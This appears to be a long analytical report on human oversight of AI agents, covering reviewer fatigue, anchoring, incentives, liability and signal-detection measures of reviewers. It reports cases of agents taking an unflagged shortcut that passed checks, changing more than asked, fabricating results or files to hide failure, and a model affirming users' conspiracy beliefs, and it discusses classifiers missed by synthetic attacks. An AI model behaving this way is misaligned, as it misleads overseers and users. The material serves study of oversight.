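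In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They were experts who knew the right method, but the answer alone didn't reveal the shortcut, and they discovered it only when they traced the steps behind the result.

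Tracing the steps takes a lot of work, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. An auditor who had to read that much for every answer would soon be doing more work than the agents saved.

Overseers need a quick way to tell whether the work is still on track. In another task, an agent had to classify when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked the work with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong.

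This check misses a smaller error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will put every label one video frame off. The program runs without an error message and the plot still looks right. Ryo knew about this fault, but looking at the plot would not reliably reveal it. The laboratory also didn't watch its agents continuously, so the example shows what a monitor could look for, not how well people monitor agents in real time.

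The scientists could steer the agent away from both mistakes by spelling out the method, but the team argued over how much to specify. A short prompt let the agent choose its own method, and in one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with that prompt. A detailed prompt supplied intermediate steps and ready-made functions, but it cost more to run, and the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. That doesn't matter to a scientist who just wants the work done, but writing a detailed prompt takes much of the time that delegation was supposed to save, and the prompt protects only against mistakes that someone has thought of.

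These cases show why telling people to watch more closely is poor advice unless someone also tells them what to look for. There are only a few cases, all from one laboratory, so they can't be used to estimate how often each kind of oversight fails.

### When human intervention makes results worse

An overseer who is looking hard for faults may also "correct" things that were right. Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct answers. The reviewer then changes the share of correct answers by

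*eh* − (1 − *e*)*f*

If *e* is 10%, *h* is 60% and *f* is 5%, the reviewer raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. If the system improves until it is wrong in 2% of cases, an equally careful reviewer lowers accuracy by 3.7 points. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, the reviewer is still worth having at that error rate.

Experiments show a similar pattern. The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, mentioned earlier, found that people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that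 the losses were in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains. It also reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

Newer evidence doesn't suggest that the problem is fading. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied a great deal between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

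Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either would alone. The meta-analyses test only the last, so they don't show that oversight usually does harm. A radiologist who slightly lowers a good system's average accuracy may still notice when it breaks. An experimenter can tell afterwards whether the person or the AI did better, but a hospital that isn't sure its software still works as well as it did last year can't simply choose the better one.

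The findings are a good reason not to have people second-guess every output of a system that is more accurate than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That association doesn't prove cause, but it is consistent with people helping most where the system is often wrong and they are often right.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

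The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have people record their own judgement first, a form of cognitive forcing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, partly because it also leaves a record for auditors to study.

In the heart-sound trial, Neely reports, physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the final block, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. With only 48 physicians, the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it gives no sign that it helps. One possible reason is that physicians don't have to keep the answer they record. A physician who is unsure about a faint murmur can write down "normal" and still defer to a confident answer from the AI.

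A record of physicians' first answers may be more useful than the effect that answering first has on each physician. Suppose each heart sound is either normal or abnormal, physicians' first answers are right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers will match those of a 90% accurate AI in 66% of cases (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). If the AI becomes always wrong, agreement falls to 30%. A hospital that logged the first answers would notice the drop within a few dozen cases, even if no physician did. A decline to 60% accuracy would lower agreement only to 54%, so it would take more cases to distinguish from chance variation. According to Neely, the trial's researchers also favour monitoring patterns across many decisions at the organisational level.

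An overseer who makes a judgment before seeing the AI's answer repeats the work, which is practical for a heart sound but not for a thousand lines of code. An engineer can still write down beforehand which files the agent should need to change and roughly what result to expect. Ryo's knowledge that a fly's legs alternate served the same purpose, because it gave him an independent way to check the agent's output.

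### Batches, better-chosen approvals and breaks

In batch review, the agent finishes a sensible unit of work before the overseer examines it as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues argue that related actions, such as the repeated refusals of the agent that turned students away, are easier to judge side by side. The survey by Wu and colleagues indirectly supports this. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. But 55% of the developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, so a batch can easily become too big. Batching is also unsuitable for irreversible actions, because the agent will already have sent the email or deleted the files by the time the overseer sees the batch.

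Another approach is to ask for approval less often. A company can let the agent work without interruption in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. The company can also ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, or have software screen the agent's actions and stop only the risky ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares these designs. A sandbox works only if someone has configured it correctly. The paper describes risk-based screening as the only design that combines low user fatigue with high security, but had found no product that used it as of May 2026.

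Anthropic's auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users since August 2026, comes close to that design. A classifier checks each action, and if it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

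Screening should also make faults less rare among the commands a person reviews. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a screen refers 89% of the dangerous commands and 1% of the harmless ones to a person. Out of 100,000 commands, the person sees 1,088, of which about one in 12 is dangerous. Someone could plausibly stay alert while reviewing these, but nobody would look at the 11 dangerous commands the screen missed. Attackers will also try to get past the screen. When Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

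Many approval requests also come at the wrong moments. The developers in the survey most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands, which most permission requests are about. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the task. Approval requests would be better timed if agents also paused when the instructions were ambiguous, which 57% of the developers wanted, or when they departed from a plan approved at the start.

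Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment makes this sensible, but the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention. Even if it does, the refusal rate would likely rise no higher than its early level of 17%, which is still poor. Rotation also has a drawback, because the person taking over doesn't know what the agent has been doing, like Bainbridge's operators without their half-hour in the control room. Rotation probably suits a queue of separate cases, such as insurance claims, better than one long project.

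### Whether better tools and explanations will be enough

In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from working with AI when it explained its answers. This gives some support to people who think the problem is one of tools, and that clearer explanations and richer logs will solve it. But the meta-analysis compared people working with AI to people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help anyone catch the AI's mistakes.

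Mitchell and colleagues reply that better tools are necessary but insufficient. Users rarely study explanations closely, and an explanation can be wrong or act as another anchor for their judgment. *Let the Agent Do It?* also concludes that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. The 7,230-word log included everything, but it was almost useless to someone with five minutes to read it. In medicine, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) similarly argues that relying on clinicians' vigilance is unsafe, and suggests designs that would support that vigilance.

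The tools that seem most promising reduce what a person has to notice. Ryo's plot turned thousands of coordinates into two lines that anyone who knows how flies walk can judge at a glance. The one-frame error needs a different tool, a short program that compares the labels with a few frames whose correct labels are known. Once someone has written and tested that program, no one has to watch for this error. But someone first has to know that the error is possible and decide that guarding against it is worth an afternoon.

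Tools also don't determine how much time people have for review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers covered most changes by 2026, yet the typical human reviewer commented on only about three changes a month, the same as before the boom. That may have been enough, given the AI's help. If it wasn't, the company would have needed to give people more time for review or merge fewer changes, but its target rewarded merging more.

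## Whether people are willing to check and intervene

People may have the capacity to oversee AI, meaning the knowledge, time and authority to find faults, but lack the motivation, or readiness, to use it. An engineer with a target for merged changes, for example, gains little by spending an afternoon checking a colleague's AI-written code, and may miss the target as a result. Overseers also need motivation to act once they find a fault, because stopping a release on a Friday evening annoys people and may turn out to have been unnecessary.

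Reviewers can lose the motivation to check an AI's work while still being able to do it. Motivation can also return faster than ability, because a reviewer who has stopped bothering needs only a reason to start again, while one who has lost the skill has to rebuild it.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer cares only about their own costs and benefits. They will check a piece of AI output when

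*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the output has a fault, *q* is the chance that a check catches it, *L* is what the reviewer loses if the fault gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI system drafts supply contracts, and 1% of them contain a serious mistake. A lawyer who checks a contract catches 80% of these mistakes. Each one that gets through costs the lawyer an average of $2,000 in lost pay and reputation, so checking a contract is worth $16 to the lawyer (0.01 × 0.8 × $2,000). If the check takes $25 worth of time and effort, the lawyer will skip it. But if the mistake costs everyone it affects a total of $20,000, the same check is worth $160 to society.

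A more reliable AI system makes the lawyer even less inclined to check. The table shows what happens to 10,000 contracts at three fault rates.

| Fault rate | Value of a check to the lawyer | Value to society | Does the lawyer check? | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $32 | $320 | Yes | 40 |
| 1% | $16 | $160 | No | 100 |
| 0.1% | $1.60 | $16 | No | 10 |

When the fault rate halves from 2% to 1%, more faults get through because the lawyer stops checking. At 0.1%, a $25 check isn't worth it for society either, so the lawyer is right to skip it. The lawyer's interests conflict with society's only when the fault rate is between about 0.16% and 1.56%. An AI system that improves steadily will pass through that range, and may stay in it for years.

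The lawyer also has to guess the fault rate, and someone who has stopped checking finds no faults, which makes the system look better than it is. Loss of skill weakens the motivation to check too. If the lawyer catches only 40% of mistakes, a check at the 1% fault rate is worth $8.

Most people aren't this calculating. A lawyer may check because they like the client or take pride in their work, and either motive can outweigh $9. The formula is still useful for finding out how much an employer relies on these motives.

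### When companies choose not to check

Companies face a similar choice on a larger scale. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents can do more and more work but people still have to verify it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

Each task in the model has two costs. The cost of automating it is

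*c*ₐ = *i* / *K*

where *i* is the difficulty of the task and *K* combines computing power with reusable knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

*c*ₕ = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the truth about the result to emerge, and *S* is the expert's accumulated experience. A programmer learns within moments that code doesn't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing.

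A company automates a task if that costs less than paying a person to do it, and verifies the result if that costs less than its verification budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone". As computing power grows, automation gets cheaper and spreads to more tasks. But verification depends on people's time and experience, which grow much more slowly, so the zone expands.

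The number of experienced people may even shrink. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work (*T*ₘ) or simulated practice (*T*ₛ), and lose it at a rate *d*. Over time it settles at

*S*\* = (*T*ₘ + *T*ₛ) / *d*

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and none on simulated practice, and their experience fades by 10% a year. Their experience then settles at 4 units. With a wage of $100 and a delay of 2 units, verifying a result costs $50, which is within the company's $60 budget. If AI takes over half of the routine work, experience eventually falls to 2 units and the cost doubles to $100, so the company stops verifying. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", in which companies save money by giving beginners' work to AI and later lack the experts those beginners would have become. In this example, spending 20% of people's time on simulated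 practice would prevent this loss of experience.

The model's budget depends on how much of the harm the company has to pay for. The harm from unverified work is

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*A*

where *τ* is how well the agents' behaviour matches human intentions, from 0 to 1, *s* is the share of their work that someone verifies, and *A* is the amount of work they do. The company weighs the cost of verification against the part of *X* for which it is liable. If it pays for very little of the harm, leaving the work unverified is the profitable choice. A larger *τ* also reduces the budget, for the same reason that the lawyer checks less when the drafts improve. And because one company's checking produces tools and lessons that others can use for free, each has a reason to leave the work to the rest.

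The conclusion about budgets depends only on the premise that companies don't bear the full cost of their mistakes, which is often true. The missing junior loop depends on more doubtful assumptions.

Catalini and colleagues assume rather than derive that routine human work declines as AI improves. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. But the fall was concentrated where AI mainly replaced people's work, and employment held steady or grew where AI mainly assisted them. The loss of junior jobs therefore depends partly on how companies choose to use AI. It would also take years for a drop in beginners to cause a shortage of experts.

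In the equation for experience, time spent verifying adds nothing. This seems wrong for someone who decides an insurance claim before seeing the AI's answer, because they practise while they verify. It is more plausible for someone who skims finished work.

Catalini and colleagues also hold wages fixed in the core model. If verifiers became scarce, their pay would probably rise, and more people would train for the job. An extension lets wages rise with experience, but it assumes they rise faster than experts' efficiency. Experienced people then become more expensive to use as verifiers, so losing experience makes verification cheaper, which is the opposite of what happens in the missing junior loop.

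Lastly, Catalini and colleagues assume that an AI system verifying another AI system shares its blind spots. They accept that such checks would be cheap, but to account for this they multiply the rate at which agents drift from human intentions by a factor much larger than one, which they don't estimate. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automatic classifier stopped far more of them than the human testers did, so an AI check can be better than a human one. Shared blind spots may still matter for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

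In the model, experts also have their own reason to hold back. Their corrections to an AI system become training data that helps it replace them, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". They expect most experts to cooperate anyway, because if one refuses, a competitor will take the money.

### Making people accountable

Holding reviewers accountable for the result is one way to give them a greater stake in it. Psychologists who study automation in aviation have tested this. They have also measured how much less carefully people watch their instruments when they have an automated aid.

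*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flight task on a computer, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though they knew that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right.

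Excessive faith in the aid can't explain this. The students guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still didn't watch the gauges closely enough. They weren't simply overloaded either, since the other group did the same task without the aid and missed almost nothing. The aid was still useful overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't.

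In a separate experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making professional pilots accountable affected their performance in simulated flights. It had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also focused on whether people saw themselves as accountable.

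The researchers compared pilots who did and didn't feel accountable only after the experiment, so the comparison can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gives more direct support. In this experiment, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable.

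The results may differ because pilots are already accountable for their passengers' safety, so a researcher's instruction adds little, while students start with almost nothing at stake. If so, asking an experienced radiologist to sign another form won't achieve much. The same request might have more effect on a temporary worker who approves hundreds of AI decisions and never learns their outcomes.

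### Shared responsibility and blame without power

Responsibility also weakens when several people share it. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* applies the bystander effect to AI. In classic experiments by Darley and Latané, people felt less responsible for helping in an emergency when they believed others knew about it. Someone who sees an odd number on a dashboard may similarly assume that another team would already have noticed a real problem. The article is a consultancy's explainer and reports no experiments on AI overseers, but the contract example shows how this could happen even when no one makes an error of judgement.

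At a fault rate of 2%, a check is worth $32 to a lawyer working alone. A lawyer who believes a colleague has already checked the contract just as carefully expects only a fifth of the faults to remain, so a second check seems worth only $6.40 and it makes sense to skip it. If the colleague reasons the same way about the lawyer, nobody checks, and 200 faults get through in 10,000 contracts instead of the 40 that would get through if one of them had checked. An AI reviewer could have the same effect if people assume it has already caught everything important.

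Adding blame doesn't necessarily solve this. The *L* in the formula is the loss that a reviewer can avoid by catching the fault. If the lawyer loses $2,000 whether or not they checked, a check is worth nothing to them. The same is true if they have no power to reject a contract, or no time to read it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of AI agents are often in this position. Company guidelines and on-screen messages tell them to "audit" outputs and "double-check" for mistakes, but they mostly lack the tools to do so. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that in such cases a person can remain formally responsible while relying on the machine.

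Output targets discourage checking by raising its cost. An engineer who spends an hour on a review also falls an hour behind on the target. Suppose falling behind adds $10 to the lawyer's $25 cost per check. Even at a 2% fault rate, a check would then cost $35, more than the $32 it is worth. The lawyer would have a reason to stop checking without being told to, and the manager who set the target may sincerely believe that every contract gets a careful review.

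### Agreeable AI and attachment to it

People may also stop looking for faults because they enjoy working with a system that flatters and agrees with them, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) reports a study in *Science* in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Users preferred and trusted the more agreeable models, and were more likely to return to them. Banks worries that professionals who get used to this will ask colleagues for advice less often and take criticism less well. This is a prediction in an opinion article, but it would matter to oversight because people often discover what they have overlooked when a colleague objects.

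*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how people defer to an AI system in everyday use, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each relevant conversation so that the researchers didn't have to read users' messages. The ratings covered three ways a conversation could disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation usually doesn't show whether harm followed.

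Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 a day. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of elaborate conspiracies. In others, users asked what to say to a partner, sent Claude's words unchanged and came back for the next message. Evidence of actual harm appeared in fewer conversations, 0.048% for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for actions, including messages that users regretted and said were not really theirs. These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice won't return to the chat to say so.

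Rates of both potential and actual disempowerment were higher when users were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Some users described Claude as a partner and were distressed at the thought of losing it. Such users might be reluctant to report a fault if that could lead the company to change the system, although Sharma and colleagues didn't test this.

In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations where users had apparently come to believe something false. But where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, ratings were well below average. It seems that users rate a conversation lower when they notice the harm, and that they have trouble noticing their own false beliefs.

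The study is only indirect evidence about oversight at work. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Someone who lets Claude write their messages to a partner may still review its code carefully. Sharma and colleagues also stress that they measured what happened in a conversation, not whether users lost any ability. The ratings are more directly relevant because developers train models on ratings like these.

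### The approval feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues worry that training on tired people's approvals could make oversight worse. This would involve five steps in sequence, and the evidence differs for each.

1. *Tired overseers approve more.* Anthropic's experiment supports this, since testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on. It covered one kind of decision in a test environment.
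2. *Developers use the approvals as a training signal.* Developers do train models on human ratings, and they often evaluate agents by whether users accept the work. Mitchell and colleagues don't show how far users' clicks on an agent's requests feed into training.
3. *The signal favours output that is easy to approve.* The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study and users' preference for agreeable models point this way, but both concern chatbots. Nobody has shown it for approvals of agents' plans.
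4. *Training makes agents produce more of that output.* Research has shown that training on human feedback can make chatbots more sycophantic. That it also leads agents to write overconfident summaries or hide awkward details is a conjecture.
5. *The new output makes overseers check even less.* Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. No study has followed the effect through repeated rounds of training.

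Each step is plausible, but the whole loop is still a hypothesis. Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing the third step. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. They then chose among the answers with a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer and used in training AI systems. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Training with this model would therefore neither have made the problem much worse nor corrected it. The model's developer trains for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a preference model trained only on users' approval might behave differently.

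The share of reviews done by tired people also matters. Suppose an agent has made a doubtful change and can describe it in a short, confident summary or in a longer report that flags the doubt. Alert reviewers approve 50% of the summaries and 80% of the reports, because they trust an agent that admits a problem. Tired reviewers approve 95% of the summaries and 70% of the reports. With these invented figures, training would favour the summary only if tired reviewers did more than about 55% of the reviews. A developer could therefore help a lot by discarding approvals from the end of long sessions.

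Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent could learn which failures its overseers tend to notice and keep its problems out of sight. They cite experiments in which agents that couldn't complete a task made up results or files without telling the user. These experiments show that agents sometimes hide failure, but not that they have learned to do so from particular overseers' habits.

Developers increasingly use AI systems instead of people to rate answers. If they hardly use human ratings, a tired reviewer's approval matters less, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that human feedback also becomes a weaker way to correct the system.

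### Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval

A reviewer who benefits when work goes ahead has a reason not to find faults in it. Suppose the lawyer in the contract example earns a $500 commission on each contract the company signs, and any contract found to have a serious mistake goes unsigned. Catching the mistake still saves the lawyer $2,000 but now loses them the $500 commission. At a fault rate of 2%, the value of a check falls from $32 to $24, just below its cost.

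Giving the review to someone without a commission removes this problem. That is harder to arrange with AI agents, because the person who wants the task done usually also approves each step. A company can let that user approve most steps and have a colleague review the few that could do serious damage. The colleague will know less about the task, however, and may care less about whether it succeeds. If they lose nothing by saying no, they could hold up good work, so it helps if someone also keeps track of when that happens.

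### Rewarding people for catching faults

An employer can also pay the lawyer a bonus for each mistake caught. At the 1% fault rate, a bonus of just over $1,125 would make checking worthwhile for the lawyer, because 0.01 × 0.8 × ($2,000 + $1,125) = $25. This would cost the employer an average of about $9 per contract, far less than the $160 that a check is worth to society. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the bonus would have to exceed $29,250, more than the harm from the mistake. In that case it would be better to check a few high-risk contracts than to pay for checking them all.

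Making the check easier can have the same effect as a bonus. If a tool that highlights unusual clauses cuts the cost of a check from $25 to $15, the lawyer will do it for the original $16. This assumes that the chance of catching a mistake stays the same, but people who look only at the highlighted clauses may miss mistakes in the others.

An employer could also plant mistakes in the AI's output, known as seeded errors, and pay reviewers for finding them. If it planted one in a further 2% of contracts, a prize of about $565 for each one found would close the lawyer's $9 gap. The lawyer would also find mistakes more often, which may make the work less dull.

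Reviewers who are rewarded for finding faults may report trivial ones to collect the bonus, or spend their time on the kind of fault that pays. Mitchell and colleagues warn that once a measure of reviewers' behaviour becomes a target, people will aim for a good score instead of good oversight. They also point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer might later use the data to judge staff. An employer can reduce these problems by paying only for faults that someone else confirms and by not punishing reasonable false alarms. It should also remove targets that discourage checking, since a bonus for catching faults may do little to motivate someone who would lose a larger bonus by missing the monthly quota.

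### Oversight jobs that people can do well

People can care about their work for reasons other than money. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

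The overseers were happier when they could use their judgement, for example by looking for points that the AI tended to award wrongly or making sure borderline students got a fair grade. They wanted to know exactly what their job was and how the AI reached its grades, to make a meaningful contribution, and to discuss cases with other overseers. The researchers connected these wishes to an established model of good work, under which a job should be stimulating, let people master something, give them some autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands.

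Some participants also preferred to check the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Those are not necessarily the ones where the AI makes mistakes, so people can enjoy the checking and still miss errors. The workshops suggest that people asked to check 82 grades in 20 minutes are likely to stop caring about the task. They also produced ideas for designing oversight work, but did not test whether those ideas would help people catch more errors.

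An employer could instead give each overseer a smaller set of cases, chosen partly by risk and partly at random, and tell them what resulted from their corrections. This might help overseers feel accountable in the sense used in Mosier and colleagues' experiment, which an instruction from a manager would not. Banks would add regular contact with other professionals, the system's developers and the people its decisions affect. A grader who has met a student who failed because of a wrong grade has more reason to look for other wrong grades.

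### Liability

Liability can bring a company's interests closer to society's. If a company has to pay the full $20,000 for every faulty contract, a $25 check is worth $160 to it when 1% of contracts are faulty, so it has good reason to give its lawyers time to check. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, which applies even if the company was not careless, along with compulsory insurance and records that make faults traceable. Insurers would want to know how well their customers check their AI's work, and could charge careless ones more.

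This works only if the people harmed can prove what happened. If one in ten of them can trace the loss to the AI system and win compensation, the company expects to pay $2,000 for each fault, and the check is again worth $16. The same problem arises if the harm takes many years to appear, or is so large that the company would go bankrupt before paying for it. Catalini and colleagues also expect that a few large firms with enough capital to bear these risks could do most of the high-quality verification.

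A company can also put the pressure on the wrong person. If it makes the lawyer personally liable for $20,000 but gives them no more time, the lawyer's safest choice may be to reject every contract that looks unusual, or to find another job. A company that bears the cost itself may spend its money on a better AI system or automatic checks. This could well prevent more harm than extra human reviewers would, but it gives the company no particular reason to train the people who would have to notice if those checks stopped working.

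## How to measure oversight capacity

A company can easily count the people who review an AI system's work and the outputs they approve or override, but these counts don't measure whether the reviewers could find a fault. New reviewers may not know the code, and people can approve changes without reading them.

Overrides seem more informative because a reviewer has to disagree with the system to produce one, but the override rate depends on the AI as well as the reviewer. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and rejects 80 of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, for an override rate of 12.5%. A year later the rate has fallen to 6.5%, for one of two reasons.

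| | Faulty outputs | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | Override rate | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% | 20 |
| Now, if the AI has improved | 20 | 16 | 49 | 6.5% | 4 |
| Now, if the reviewer has got worse | 100 | 20 | 45 | 6.5% | 80 |

The override rate is the same in both cases, but 20 times as many faults get through if the reviewer has got worse. Anthropic's figures on how often its staff correct Claude are ambiguous in the same way.

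Expertise makes such counts even harder to interpret. According to *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a set of notes on an Anthropic study, experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through automatically than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often (about 9%, against 5%). They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening when it matters. Anthropic has also found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know the subject well. An expert may therefore give fewer approvals and instructions than a beginner for the same amount of agent work, and still supervise it better.

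To separate the reviewer's performance from the AI's, a company needs outputs that it already knows to be faulty or sound.

### Signal detection

Gaube and colleagues base their account of monitoring on signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, when researchers studied how well people picked out faint signals, such as an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Applied to a reviewer of AI outputs, the *hit rate* is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer objects to, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs they object to.

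The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some faults look innocent and some sound work looks odd. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the distance between the two averages is

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

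The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A reviewer who can't tell faults from sound work has a *d*′ of 0, and a higher *d*′ means the reviewer is better at telling them apart.

The reviewer's threshold, called the criterion, is

*c* = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

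A reviewer with a high *c* needs strong evidence before objecting, while one with a negative *c* objects readily. The table compares two invented reviewers, Ruth and Owen, who each check 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* | Faults caught | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 16 | 98 |
| Owen | 50% | 1.7% | 2.12 | 1.06 | 10 | 17 |

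Ruth and Owen are equally good at telling faults from sound work, but Ruth objects more readily. She objects 114 times and Owen 27 times, so a manager who counts overrides would think her far more capable. A manager who looks at how many objections were justified would prefer Owen, who was right in 37% of cases, compared with Ruth's 14%. Owen would catch as many faults as Ruth if he objected as readily as she does, so he doesn't need a course on finding them.

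Whether he should object more readily depends on what the mistakes cost. If a share *r* of changes is faulty, a missed fault costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, the threshold that keeps the total cost lowest is

*c*\* = (1/*d*′) × ln[((1 − *r*)/*r*) × (*F*/*M*)]

With 2% of changes faulty, Ruth's threshold is right if a missed fault is about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and Owen's is right if it is about five times as bad. So Owen may be just as conscientious as Ruth. Perhaps his manager complained the last time he delayed a release, and Ruth's didn't.

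The best threshold also rises as faults become rarer. That fits the labelling experiments described earlier, in which people objected less readily when targets were rare.

### Ability and willingness

The criterion, *c*, reflects how readily a reviewer objects after looking at a change, but it doesn't measure whether they looked. Reading *d*′ as ability and *c* as willingness is therefore only partly right.

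Suppose Ruth gets busy, reads half of the changes as carefully as before and approves the rest unread. Her hit rate falls to 40% and her false-alarm rate to 5%, so her *d*′ drops from 2.12 to 1.39. This looks like a loss of skill, although her skill hasn't changed.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands probably has the same problem. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they refused 3% of harmless ones, the rate at which real users reject permission requests, their *d*′ was about 0.8 and their *c* about 1.5. The low *d*′ is more likely to mean that many testers didn't read the commands than that they could barely tell dangerous ones from harmless ones. The calculation is rough because it combines refusal rates from two groups of people.

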